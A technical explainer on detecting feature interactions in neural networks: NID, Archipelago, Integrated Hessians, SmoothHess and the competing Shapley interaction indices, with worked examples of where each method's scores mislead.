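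score(S) = Σᵢ zᵢ · min |wᵢⱼ|, with the minimum over the features j in S and the sum over first-layer units i.

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from feature j to unit i, and zᵢ is the sum, over all paths from unit i to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. Because a ReLU's slope is never more than 1, changing the unit's value by 1 cannot change the output by more than zᵢ.

For example, take a network with two hidden units:

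h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃), h₂ = ReLU(0.5x₂ + 4x₃), output = 2h₁ + h₂.

The influences are 2 and 1. The pair (x₁, x₂) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, while (x₂, x₃) scores 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7 and (x₁, x₃) scores 0.2.

The minimum makes the contribution zero whenever one of the features has no connection to the unit. Tsang and colleagues compared it with five other kinds of average, and it recovered the most true interactions before the first false one. They also fitted a quadratic to ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1. If s is the smaller absolute weight and l the larger, the coefficient of x₁x₂ has size

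¾ · (1 − s²/(5l²)) · s.

The bracket is always between 0.8 and 1, so the interaction is nearly proportional to the smaller weight.

### Training and ranking

The method works best if the network has few unnecessary connections. Tsang and colleagues therefore penalize the absolute size of the weights during training, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero. In a second design, MLP-M, they also give each feature its own small network and add its output to that of the main network. This lets single-feature effects bypass the main network's shared units, where they could look like interactions.

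NID can score every pair of features, but for larger sets it uses a greedy search. For each first-layer unit, it ranks the features by absolute weight and takes the top two, the top three, and so on up to the full set as candidates. It then adds up each candidate's scores over the units that produced it. With 140 units and 30 features, this gives at most 4,060 candidates, compared with about a billion possible sets.

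At any one unit, a set can never score higher than a smaller set inside it. But different units may contribute different pairs from the same triple, so the triple's total score across units can still be higher than each pair's. NID then drops the pairs as redundant. To decide where to end the list, Tsang and colleagues fit an additive model, adding the top-ranked interactions one at a time until it predicts as well as the original network.

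### Tests on known functions

The main test used ten functions of ten features, with known interactions of various orders. Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 data points from each function, used a third of them for training, and checked how well each method ranked the pairs of features. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

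| Method | Average AUC | Lowest AUC on any function |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way analysis of variance | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Hierarchical lasso (regression with product terms) | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| RuleFit (Friedman and Popescu's partial dependence statistic) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Additive Groves (trees fitted with and without each interaction) | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| NID, ordinary network | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| NID, MLP-M | 0.92 | 0.70 |

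NID was also orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves, the strongest competitor. The separate single-feature networks improved detection on some functions but worsened it on one, which contains √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²). MLP-M approximated this term with three separate parabolas, leaving little interaction in the shared weights. On that function, MLP-M's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary network.

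The correct answers in this test come from the formulas that generated the data, so a low score can mean either that the network did not learn an interaction or that NID misread the weights. In their later survey, Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that NID only assumes that a better-fitting network gives better detection.

NID was weaker at identifying exact sets of features. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions, the greedy search often reports a single three-way interaction. In another test, with 200 features and interactions of two to five features, it found 19 to 30% of the true sets of each size. Its predicted sets were always nested inside one another, even though the true sets often weren't.

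### How the score can be wrong

The score depends only on the size of the weights. It leaves out their signs, the constants added inside each unit (the biases) and the range of the inputs. Three units with inputs between 0 and 1 show the consequences, if each feeds into the output with weight 1:

| Unit | Behaviour on these inputs | Interaction at (1,1), baseline (0,0) | NID score |
|---|---|---|---|
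| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | Always equals x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Switches on when the sum passes 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) | Always 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the unit is additive because its input is never negative. Many real features, such as ages, counts and pixel brightness, are never negative unless rescaled. If the inputs can take either sign, the same unit creates an interaction. At (1,1) with baseline (−1,−1), the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The quadratic approximation above does not reveal the problem because it assumes inputs between −1 and 1. Nine of the ten test functions also used that range.

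Two units can also cancel each other. Tsang and colleagues give the example

ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − ReLU(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The result is additive, but NID uses absolute weights, so it adds the two contributions instead of cancelling them. If all weights have magnitude 1, the score is 2, twice that of a single ReLU. The NID paper argues that exact cancellation is very unlikely in practice because training leaves random differences between weights.

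But NID's scores can mislead even when the cancellation is only approximate. If the second unit has an output weight of −0.95 instead of −1, and s stands for x₁ + x₂, the output is 0.975s + 0.025|s|. Only the |s| term is non-additive, and it is 20 times as large in a single ReLU, which equals 0.5s + 0.5|s|. NID nevertheless scores the nearly additive pair of units at 1.95 and the single ReLU at 1. A transformer discussed later shows a similar gap between large weights and actual effects.

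NID can also miss an interaction. In ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1), each first-layer unit receives only one feature, so the pair scores zero even though the features interact in the second layer, which NID does not search. But searching deeper layers creates another difficulty. In *Interpretable machine learning models via feature interaction discovery*, Tsang (2020) reports that networks trained on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ tended to keep the two products apart in the first hidden layer but mix them in the second.

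*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the connections in every layer. The method adds connections from strongest to weakest, and notes the weights at which a set of features first connects to the output and at which another feature joins that set. The set's score is the gap between these two weights. The method also uses absolute weights and ignores biases, so it does not solve the problem with ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

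### Detection around single predictions

Later work applied detection to individual predictions, beginning with *Can I trust you more?* by Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018). In *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) explain a prediction by switching its features on and off at random and recording the model's outputs. They train a small network on 5,000 of these altered inputs and look for interactions in that network, so the original model can be of any type. The random switching also removes correlations between features.

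But the weights now belong to a surrogate whose inputs are all 0 or 1. These are never negative, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is again additive. For single predictions, the researchers instead used a variant based on second derivatives, which the next section covers. They kept NID for a global summary of an advertising model, where they counted how often each set appeared across 1,000 predictions. An average can hide an interaction when positive and negative values cancel, and counting avoids this.

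*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, which detects interactions without using the network's weights. It computes the four-term difference for each pair twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. It averages the squares of the two results, then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), it correctly gives zero. Units that cancel do not distort its results either, because it works from the model's outputs.

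A detector that uses only two contexts can miss interactions that need some features present and others absent. If an effect requires three particular words to be present and two others to be absent, the detector finds only the pair of absent words. Tsang and colleagues consider such interactions unlikely, and in their tests on a language model and an image classifier, contexts beyond the first two added few new pairs.

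Archipelago scored a perfect 1.0 on each of four test functions of 40 features, while NID scored 0.94, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.56. The comparison favours Archipelago because three of the functions contain AND rules that match its two contexts exactly. Some of these rules require 20 features to have particular values. Each feature has two possible values, so only about one random input in a million satisfies such a rule, and a network trained on random samples would have almost no chance of learning it.

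Archipelago's second step scores each detected set by taking the output with only that set present and subtracting the output at the baseline. This score includes the features' separate effects, so it is not an interaction in the sense used so far. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's sentiment score by 2, and together they lower it by 3. Their interaction is +1 because they partly repeat each other, but Archipelago gives the pair −3. Reporting +1 without explanation could suggest that the words are positive together, while calling −3 the interaction would overstate how much they depend on each other.

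On film reviews, Archipelago's most extreme scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.79 for the best alternative. The explanations therefore match human judgement, but they may not match the model, which may use words in ways that people would not.

### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Even if we read one network's interactions perfectly, they may not be the interactions that exist in the world, because another network could predict equally well using different ones. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem across a Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type whose prediction error, or loss, is no more than a chosen amount above that of a reference model.

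Their interaction score measures how much the loss rises when two features are replaced with random values together, minus the sum of the rises when each is replaced separately. Because the score uses the loss instead of the output, it can be non-zero for an additive model. If y = x₁ + x₂ exactly and the features are independent with a standard normal distribution, the score is 0 with squared error but about −0.66 with absolute error.

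To explore the set, Li and colleagues multiply the reference network's inputs by factors above or below 1 for as long as the loss stays within the limit. They compared this with two other ways of finding models, using data on reoffending among 7,214 defendants in Florida. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for three pairs of features, in thousandths:

| Pair | Retraining from new random starts | Perturbing the weights | Rescaling the inputs |
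|---|---|---|---|
| Age and race | −0.008 to 0.006 | −0.26 to 0.11 | −0.89 to 2.07 |
| Prior offences and juvenile crime | −0.021 to 0.019 | −0.19 to 0.22 | −6.80 to 2.59 |
| Gender and current charge | −0.020 to 0.016 | −0.35 to 0.21 | −13.62 to 3.71 |

For all 15 pairs, the range included both positive and negative scores, whichever search method the researchers used. The sign of an interaction in one accurate model is therefore weak evidence of its sign in another. The size of the variation is much less certain. For gender and current charge, rescaling produced a range nearly 500 times as wide as retraining did. The loss limit of 0.05 was also high compared with the largest score, about 0.014, so models could differ in accuracy by more than the size of any of these interactions.

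Li and colleagues see the range as a way to recover interactions that a single model misses. In one test, they trained an accurate network whose weights ranked the true pairs barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56. Among the rescaled versions of this network, every pair's scores extended past the detection threshold. The range therefore allows for the missing interactions, but it cannot separate the true pairs from the false ones because it includes an interaction for every pair.

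## Interactions from second derivatives: Integrated Hessians

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which scores every pair of features for a single prediction using a network's second derivatives instead of its weights. A function's Hessian is the table of all its second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of features.

A simpler approach takes the mixed derivative at the input itself. Gradient-NID, the variant of NID that Tsang and colleagues used for single predictions, squares this derivative and so loses its sign. A derivative at one point also depends only on how the function behaves near that point. If a network computes XOR and its output is flat around each of the four inputs, every second derivative there is zero, although the interaction is large. Integrated Hessians avoids this by adding up derivatives along a path from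 the baseline to the input.

### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

The method builds on Integrated Gradients, a common way to score single features. All features move together in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x. A feature's score is its average slope along this line, multiplied by the distance the feature moved:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

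Since φᵢ is itself a function of the input, Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to it. The result, Γᵢⱼ, measures how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. Differentiating φᵢ with respect to xⱼ brings out a factor of α, because the point inside the integral moves only α times as far as xⱼ does. At position β on the second path, feature i is β(xᵢ − bᵢ) away from its baseline, which adds a factor of β. For two different features, this gives

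Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

The self term Γᵢᵢ has the same form plus a first-derivative term, (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

Janizek and colleagues prove that these scores satisfy several axioms. The most important, interaction completeness, is that all the terms, including the self terms, add up to f(x) − f(b). For example, if only two features differ from the baseline, their two self terms and two cross terms add up to the whole change in output. The terms for one feature also add up to its Integrated Gradients score, so if a feature interacts with no other, its self term equals that score. The scores are also linear, so the scores of a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.

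Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function. NID violates it because its scores depend on the first layer's weights. Integrated Hessians satisfies it, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores even if their mechanisms differ. Its scores therefore cannot show which mechanism a network uses.

### How interactions leak into single-feature scores

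Take f = x₁x₂ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). The slope along x₁ is x₂, which averages ½ on the path, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. Written as a function, φ₁ is x₁x₂/2, and applying the method again splits it equally:

| | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| To the score of x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| To the score of x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The four terms add up to 1, as interaction completeness requires. Neither feature has any effect alone, and the four-term interaction is 1, but the two cross terms contain only half of it. The other half is in the self terms. Janizek and colleagues describe a self term as the feature's main effect after its interactions have been subtracted. A reader who applied that description to this table would report two main effects that do not exist.

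For a product of n different features, Integrated Hessians assigns 1/n of the total to the self terms and the rest to the pairs. It therefore attributes two thirds of x₁x₂x₃, a pure three-way interaction, to interactions between pairs.

Cross terms can also miss an interaction entirely. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1,2) with baseline (0,0), the four-term interaction is 2 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. But x₂ is larger all along the path, so the function equals x₂ there and the cross terms are zero. The four-term interaction differs because it also uses the outputs at (1,0) and (0,2), which are far from the path.

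In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) illustrate the leakage with f = x₁ + x₁x₂². They credit Lundstrom and Razaviyayn with an earlier theoretical analysis of the problem. At (1,1), with baseline (0,0), x₁ alone has an effect of 1, x₂ alone has no effect, and their interaction is 1.

| Method | Self term of x₁ | Self term of x₂ | x₂'s influence on x₁'s score | x₁'s influence on x₂'s score |
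|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Meta-attributions of Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Here more than half of the interaction leaks, and x₂ receives a self term of 4/9 despite having no effect alone.

This happens because the second application of Integrated Gradients moves both features again. Baniecki and colleagues instead keep feature i at its actual value. The self term of i is the score it receives when every other feature is at the baseline. They then restore the other features one at a time, record how the score of i changes, and average these changes over all possible orders. This average is a Shapley value, which the next section explains. The resulting meta-attributions are directional, so the influence of x₂ on the score of x₁ can differ from the influence of x₁ on the score of x₂.

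The method works with any single-feature score that can be computed on masked inputs, but it only divides up that score. With gradient times input, a simpler score that ignores the path, the terms in the example add up to 4, although the output changes by only 2. The method also still assigns interactions among three or more features to pairs.

We still have to choose how to divide an interaction between its features. Integrated Gradients gives x₂ two thirds of x₁x₂² because x₂ is squared, while Shapley values give each feature half. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) also lets the division depend on how the interaction builds up between baseline and input. Compared with equal division, this changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases in a German credit dataset.

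Meta-attributions take more computation as the number of features grows, because computing them exactly requires the original score on every subset of features. Baniecki and colleagues compute them exactly for fewer than 20 features. For language models, they sample 32(d − 1) subsets of a prompt with d tokens, or 1,568 for a 50-token prompt. Integrated Hessians usually needs fewer than 300 points on the path, but each point requires second derivatives.

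They tested the approach on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They put four labelled pictures in a grid and measured how much of the explanation linked each object's name to the correct picture. With all four objects named, scores based on CLIP's attention were at chance (0.25), the best existing interaction method scored 0.86, and their meta-attributions scored 0.90. They describe their language model results as a qualitative showcase on a few prompts, without tests of faithfulness.

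### Second derivatives of ReLU networks

Second derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, including the earlier example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Integrated Hessians therefore gives this function cross terms of zero at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), and all four terms add up to only 0.31. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, the change in output, so in this case the shortfall reveals the problem.

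Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)),

where β now sets the sharpness of the bend. The network needs no retraining. As β grows, SoftPlus approaches the ReLU, and in this example the cross terms approach (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17 each. The terms again add up to 1, but about 65% of the interaction is in the self terms. A smaller β requires fewer points on the path but makes the smoothed network less like the original.

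In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) object that smoothing each unit separately gives little control over how the whole network is smoothed. They instead smooth the network's output by averaging it over normally distributed noise added to the input. SmoothHess is the Hessian of that average. Averaging the network's own second derivatives would not work, because they are all zero.

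To calculate it, they extend Stein's lemma, an identity that turns averages of derivatives into averages of simpler quantities multiplied by the noise. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the interaction is

Hᵢⱼ = average of δᵢ · ∂f/∂xⱼ(x + δ), divided by σ².

The method adds random noise to the input, computes the ordinary gradient at each noisy input, multiplies each gradient by its noise, and averages the products. If the slope along xⱼ tends to be higher when the noise raises xᵢ, the interaction is positive.

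SmoothHess needs no baseline, but its result depends on the amount of noise. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1,1), the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is practically zero with σ = 0.1, because the kink is too far away, and 0.21 with σ = 0.5. Computing the full table of pairwise interactions also takes a lot of computation for large inputs. Torop and colleagues put the number of entries at about 10¹⁰ for typical images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

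### Experiments with Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues first tested whether the method finds known interactions. They generated data with five independent features and made each label a weighted sum of all ten pairwise interactions, with weights from 1 to 10 in absolute value. One dataset used products and the other used minimums and maximums. The researchers trained smooth networks on both and measured the correlation between each method's ranking of the interactions and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

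| Method | Products, averaged over data | Products, single predictions | Min/max, averaged over data | Min/max, single predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| NID | 0.86 | – | 0.88 | – |

With a zero baseline, every cross term shrinks by the same factor, so rankings of products cannot reveal the leakage. The weak result for single min/max predictions is consistent with the max(x₁, x₂) example, but the path cannot fully explain it, because the Shapley interaction index does not depend on the path and did no better.

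A second test used ten features and 20 interacting pairs. For each method, the researchers replaced the top-ranked interactions with noise, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. According to the main text, Integrated Hessians beat every other method on all five types of interaction, but according to the appendix, it tied with a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index. Integrated Hessians was much faster, though. With 500 features, the sampled index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 predictions.

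The language example compares two classifiers of film reviews on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence. A simpler convolutional network, which combines nearby words, rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as "movie" with "bad". DistilBERT was also more accurate overall, at 0.91 against 0.82. Janizek and colleagues suggest that its handling of negation is one reason, though a single example sentence is weak evidence for this.

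DistilBERT also had positive interactions between negative adjectives. Adding three more negative adjectives to "a bad movie" barely changed its confidence that the review was negative, which was 0.9981 for "a bad movie" and 0.9984 for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The positive sign indicates repetition, as with "bad" and "awful" in the previous section. Many other interactions on real reviews had no intuitive interpretation. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the training data may have been too limited, or that the model had learned interactions among more than two words.

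### Experiments with SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues trained a network on data where the output was Kx₁x₂ and K was 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. At the origin, SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the average of the four values, for all but the smallest amounts of noise, while the SoftPlus version rarely did. This result confirms that Gaussian smoothing treats all directions equally. But 2.5 is a poor summary of the function because it doesn't show the strong negative interaction in the quadrant where K was −10.

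In the main test, they used each method's derivatives to predict the network's output at random points near an image. The table gives the mean squared error for an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, measured on the logit of the predicted class:

| Derivatives used | Within distance 0.25 | Within 0.5 | Within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Smoothed gradient only | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
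| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| Smoothed gradient and SmoothHess | 0.0010 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons across three image datasets, even though the researchers tried only three noise levels for it and more than 100 values of β for SoftPlus. On MNIST, its error was only 17 to 20% below SoftPlus's for the same kind of output. A Hessian also includes each feature's own curvature, so the gain over the smoothed gradient does not come from interactions alone.

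### The impossibility theorem

Completeness makes scores easy to interpret as shares of a total, but a share may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every single-feature method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

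Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly from its current value. Two functions of one feature show the difficulty, with input 1 and baseline 0:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, then 3 − 2x

Both f and g equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each, even though f is rising at the input and g is falling.

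The theorem generalizes this to any two behaviours near an input. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine either behaviour with piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks are. Then for any rule that chooses between the two behaviours from the scores alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

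where these are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for models with the first and the second behaviour. Random guessing does equally well.

The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a flexible class. The scores may still be right about a particular trained network, and the theorem does not apply to linear models or to conclusions that use further knowledge about the model. One can also change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect over 90% of cases where a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, without false alarms, if its output cannot change too steeply.

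They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scores for groups of features can avoid it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models disagree about them. Both impossibility results also concern scores for single features.

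Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove their theorem for interaction scores. An appendix extends it to several features at once, but the behaviour to be identified is still a sum of separate effects, and the models in the proof are also additive. For an additive model, the cross terms of Integrated Hessians are zero and the self terms equal the Integrated Gradients scores. Two additive models with the same Integrated Gradients scores therefore have the same Integrated Hessians, so using Integrated Hessians does not help answer the theorem's questions about single features.

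Questions about interactions would need a separate theorem, but one example shows that the same problem can arise. The functions x₁x₂ and 2x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂² have identical Integrated Hessians at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), with all four terms equal to ¼. But their mixed derivatives at that point are +1 and −2. Near the input, increasing one feature raises the marginal effect of the other in the first function and lowers it in the second.

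## Dividing credit among groups of features: the rival Shapley interaction indices

An interaction index gives one score to each set of features up to a chosen size. Most indices in use extend the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a model, the features are the players, and the value function v(S) is what the players in a set S win together. A short list of requirements leaves only one way to divide the output among single features, but many ways when pairs and larger sets also receive scores. There are therefore several competing indices, and they can give different answers about whether two features help or hinder each other.

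### The Shapley value and its four axioms

Suppose the features join one at a time, starting from the baseline. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in output when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. In the earlier review example, "not" lowers the score by 0.5 if it joins first and by 3.5 if "good" is already present, so its Shapley value is −2. "Good" raises the score by 2 if it joins first and lowers it by 1 if "not" is already present, so its value is +0.5. The two values add up to −1.5, the output for "not good".

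For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [t!(n − t − 1)!/n!] · [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)], summed over all sets T that do not contain i,

where t is the number of features in T. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency (completeness in the previous section): the scores add up to the total change in output from the baseline.
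- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions are the weighted sums of their scores.

According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's own list had only three conditions because his efficiency condition also covered features without influence.

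The axioms allow only one answer. If a model has ten features and its value function is the AND of three of them, the dummy axiom gives the other seven zero. Symmetry gives the three members equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 1, so each is 1/3. Any value function is a weighted sum of such AND rules, with the Möbius coefficients as weights, so by linearity each coefficient a(T) is split equally among the members of T.

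### Why the axioms leave pairs undecided

Now suppose the summary may also include pairs. Take a model with three features whose output is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Symmetry requires every single feature to have the same score, s, and every pair to have the same score, p. Efficiency requires 3s + 3p = 1. The dummy axiom adds nothing because every feature matters, and linearity only relates this function's scores to those of other functions.

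That leaves one equation with two unknowns. Giving each single feature 1/3 and each pair 0 satisfies it, and so does giving each feature 0 and each pair 1/3. Integrated Hessians, from the previous section, gives each feature 1/9 and each pair 2/9. To get a unique index, researchers have to add a requirement or drop one.

The main proposals all build on the discrete derivative from the first section, Δ_S v(T), which measures the interaction among the features in S when those in T are also present. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) proves that any index satisfying linearity, dummy and symmetry is a weighted sum of these derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of S and T. The dispute is therefore about how much weight to give each size of T.

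### How one feature changes another's share

Grabisch and Roubens wanted to explain why a player has a high Shapley value. Two players might achieve little separately and a great deal together, and their individual values would not show this. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) credits Guillermo Owen with an earlier interaction index for pairs, which Grabisch and Roubens extended to sets of any size.

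The extra requirement is a recursive axiom. For a pair, the interaction must equal one feature's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the three-way AND, if feature 2 is always present, features 1 and 3 form a two-way AND and feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2. If feature 2 is always absent, the output is always 0, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is therefore 1/2.

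The resulting Shapley interaction index is

I(S) = Σ [t!(n − t − s)!/(n − s + 1)!] · Δ_S v(T), summed over all sets T that share no feature with S,

where s is now the number of features in S. For pairs, this gives every context size, from no other features to all of them, the same total weight.

Grabisch and Roubens apply the same recursion to the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives equal weight to every context rather than to every context size. The result is the Banzhaf interaction index, in which each derivative has weight 1/2^(n−s). For the three-way AND, the index is 1/4 for each single feature and 1/2 for each pair.

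The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. In the three-way AND, the output is 1, but the single features get 1/3 each and the pairs 1/2 each, for a total of 2.5. The total exceeds the output because Grabisch and Roubens define the "interaction" of a single player as its ordinary Shapley value, so the single scores already add up to the whole output. Someone who reads all six scores as shares of the output would count much of it more than once.

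Subtracting half of each pair's score from each of its two features restores the total. Each single feature then gets 1/3 − ½(1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) describes a general version of this correction, called n-Shapley values, for any maximum order.

### Keeping larger interactions out of the smaller sets

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. For an AND of n features, its pair scores add up to n/2, so the inflation grows with the size of the interaction. They keep efficiency and replace the recursive axiom with an interaction distribution axiom, which requires that, in a summary up to order k, an AND of a set of features contribute nothing to smaller subsets with fewer than k members. In a summary that goes up to pairs, single-feature scores therefore contain no interactions.

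The only index that meets all these requirements is Shapley-Taylor:

- for sets smaller than k, I(S) = Δ_S v(∅), the Möbius coefficient;
- for sets of size k, I(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ_S v(T)/C(n − 1, t), summed over all sets T that share no feature with S.

Here ∅ is the empty set and C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. The index assigns the derivatives at the baseline to the sets smaller than k and divides the remainder among the sets of size k.

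In the three-way AND, no feature changes the output alone, so the single scores are 0 and each pair gets 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 0 or 1. Shapley-Taylor gives each single feature 1 and each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, and restoring efficiency changes the single scores to 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but those scores would not add up to the total of 3 + c.) When c is above 6, each feature gets a negative single score even though it never lowers the output.

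Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that, under the axiom, the scores of the largest sets in the summary also include interactions among even larger sets. When the summary stops at pairs, a pair's score therefore mixes the pair's own interaction with parts of larger ones. Raising k reduces this mixing but lengthens the explanation.

They tried the index on a film review classifier. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", one interaction that captured the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the output. Because the exact formula was too slow for long sentences, they first used Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those. This shortcut can miss words that matter in combination but have low individual scores.

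### Fitting the closest surrogate

Tsai and colleagues start from a different property of the Shapley value. It also gives the best additive approximation to the value function, under a particular weighting of the feature sets. Faith-Shap extends the approximation to larger sets. It chooses the scores E(T) that minimize

Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ E(T)]²,

where the outer sum is over all sets S and the inner sum is over the sets T inside S with at most k features. The weights are

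μ(S) ∝ (n − 1)/[C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

with infinite weight on the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. That requirement enforces efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among indices defined by such a regression, only this one satisfies all four axioms.

For the three-way AND, we can solve the regression by hand. The surrogate predicts s when one feature is present and 2s + p when two are, while the true output is 0 in both cases. All six of these sets have the same weight, so we minimize s² + (2s + p)². Efficiency requires p = 1/3 − s, so 2s + p = s + 1/3 and the sum becomes s² + (s + 1/3)². The minimum is at s = −1/6, which gives p = 1/2.

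| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum with one feature present | Sum with two present | Sum with three present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| True output | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Faith-Shap's total squared error is 1/6, half that of Shapley-Taylor. But its surrogate predicts 1/6 when two features are present and the model outputs 0. No set of scores for single features and pairs can reproduce this model, so the regression spreads the error across subsets of features, which is why each feature's individual score is −1/6. None of the three features ever lowers the output, yet a reader of the scores would conclude that each one does and that any two strongly reinforce each other.

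The complaint about negative effects in x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ also applies to Faith-Shap, because it too gives each single feature 1 − c/6. Faith-Shap gives the same scores as the corrected Shapley interaction index when no interaction involves more than three features. For a four-way AND, Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.30 and the corrected index gives 0.33.

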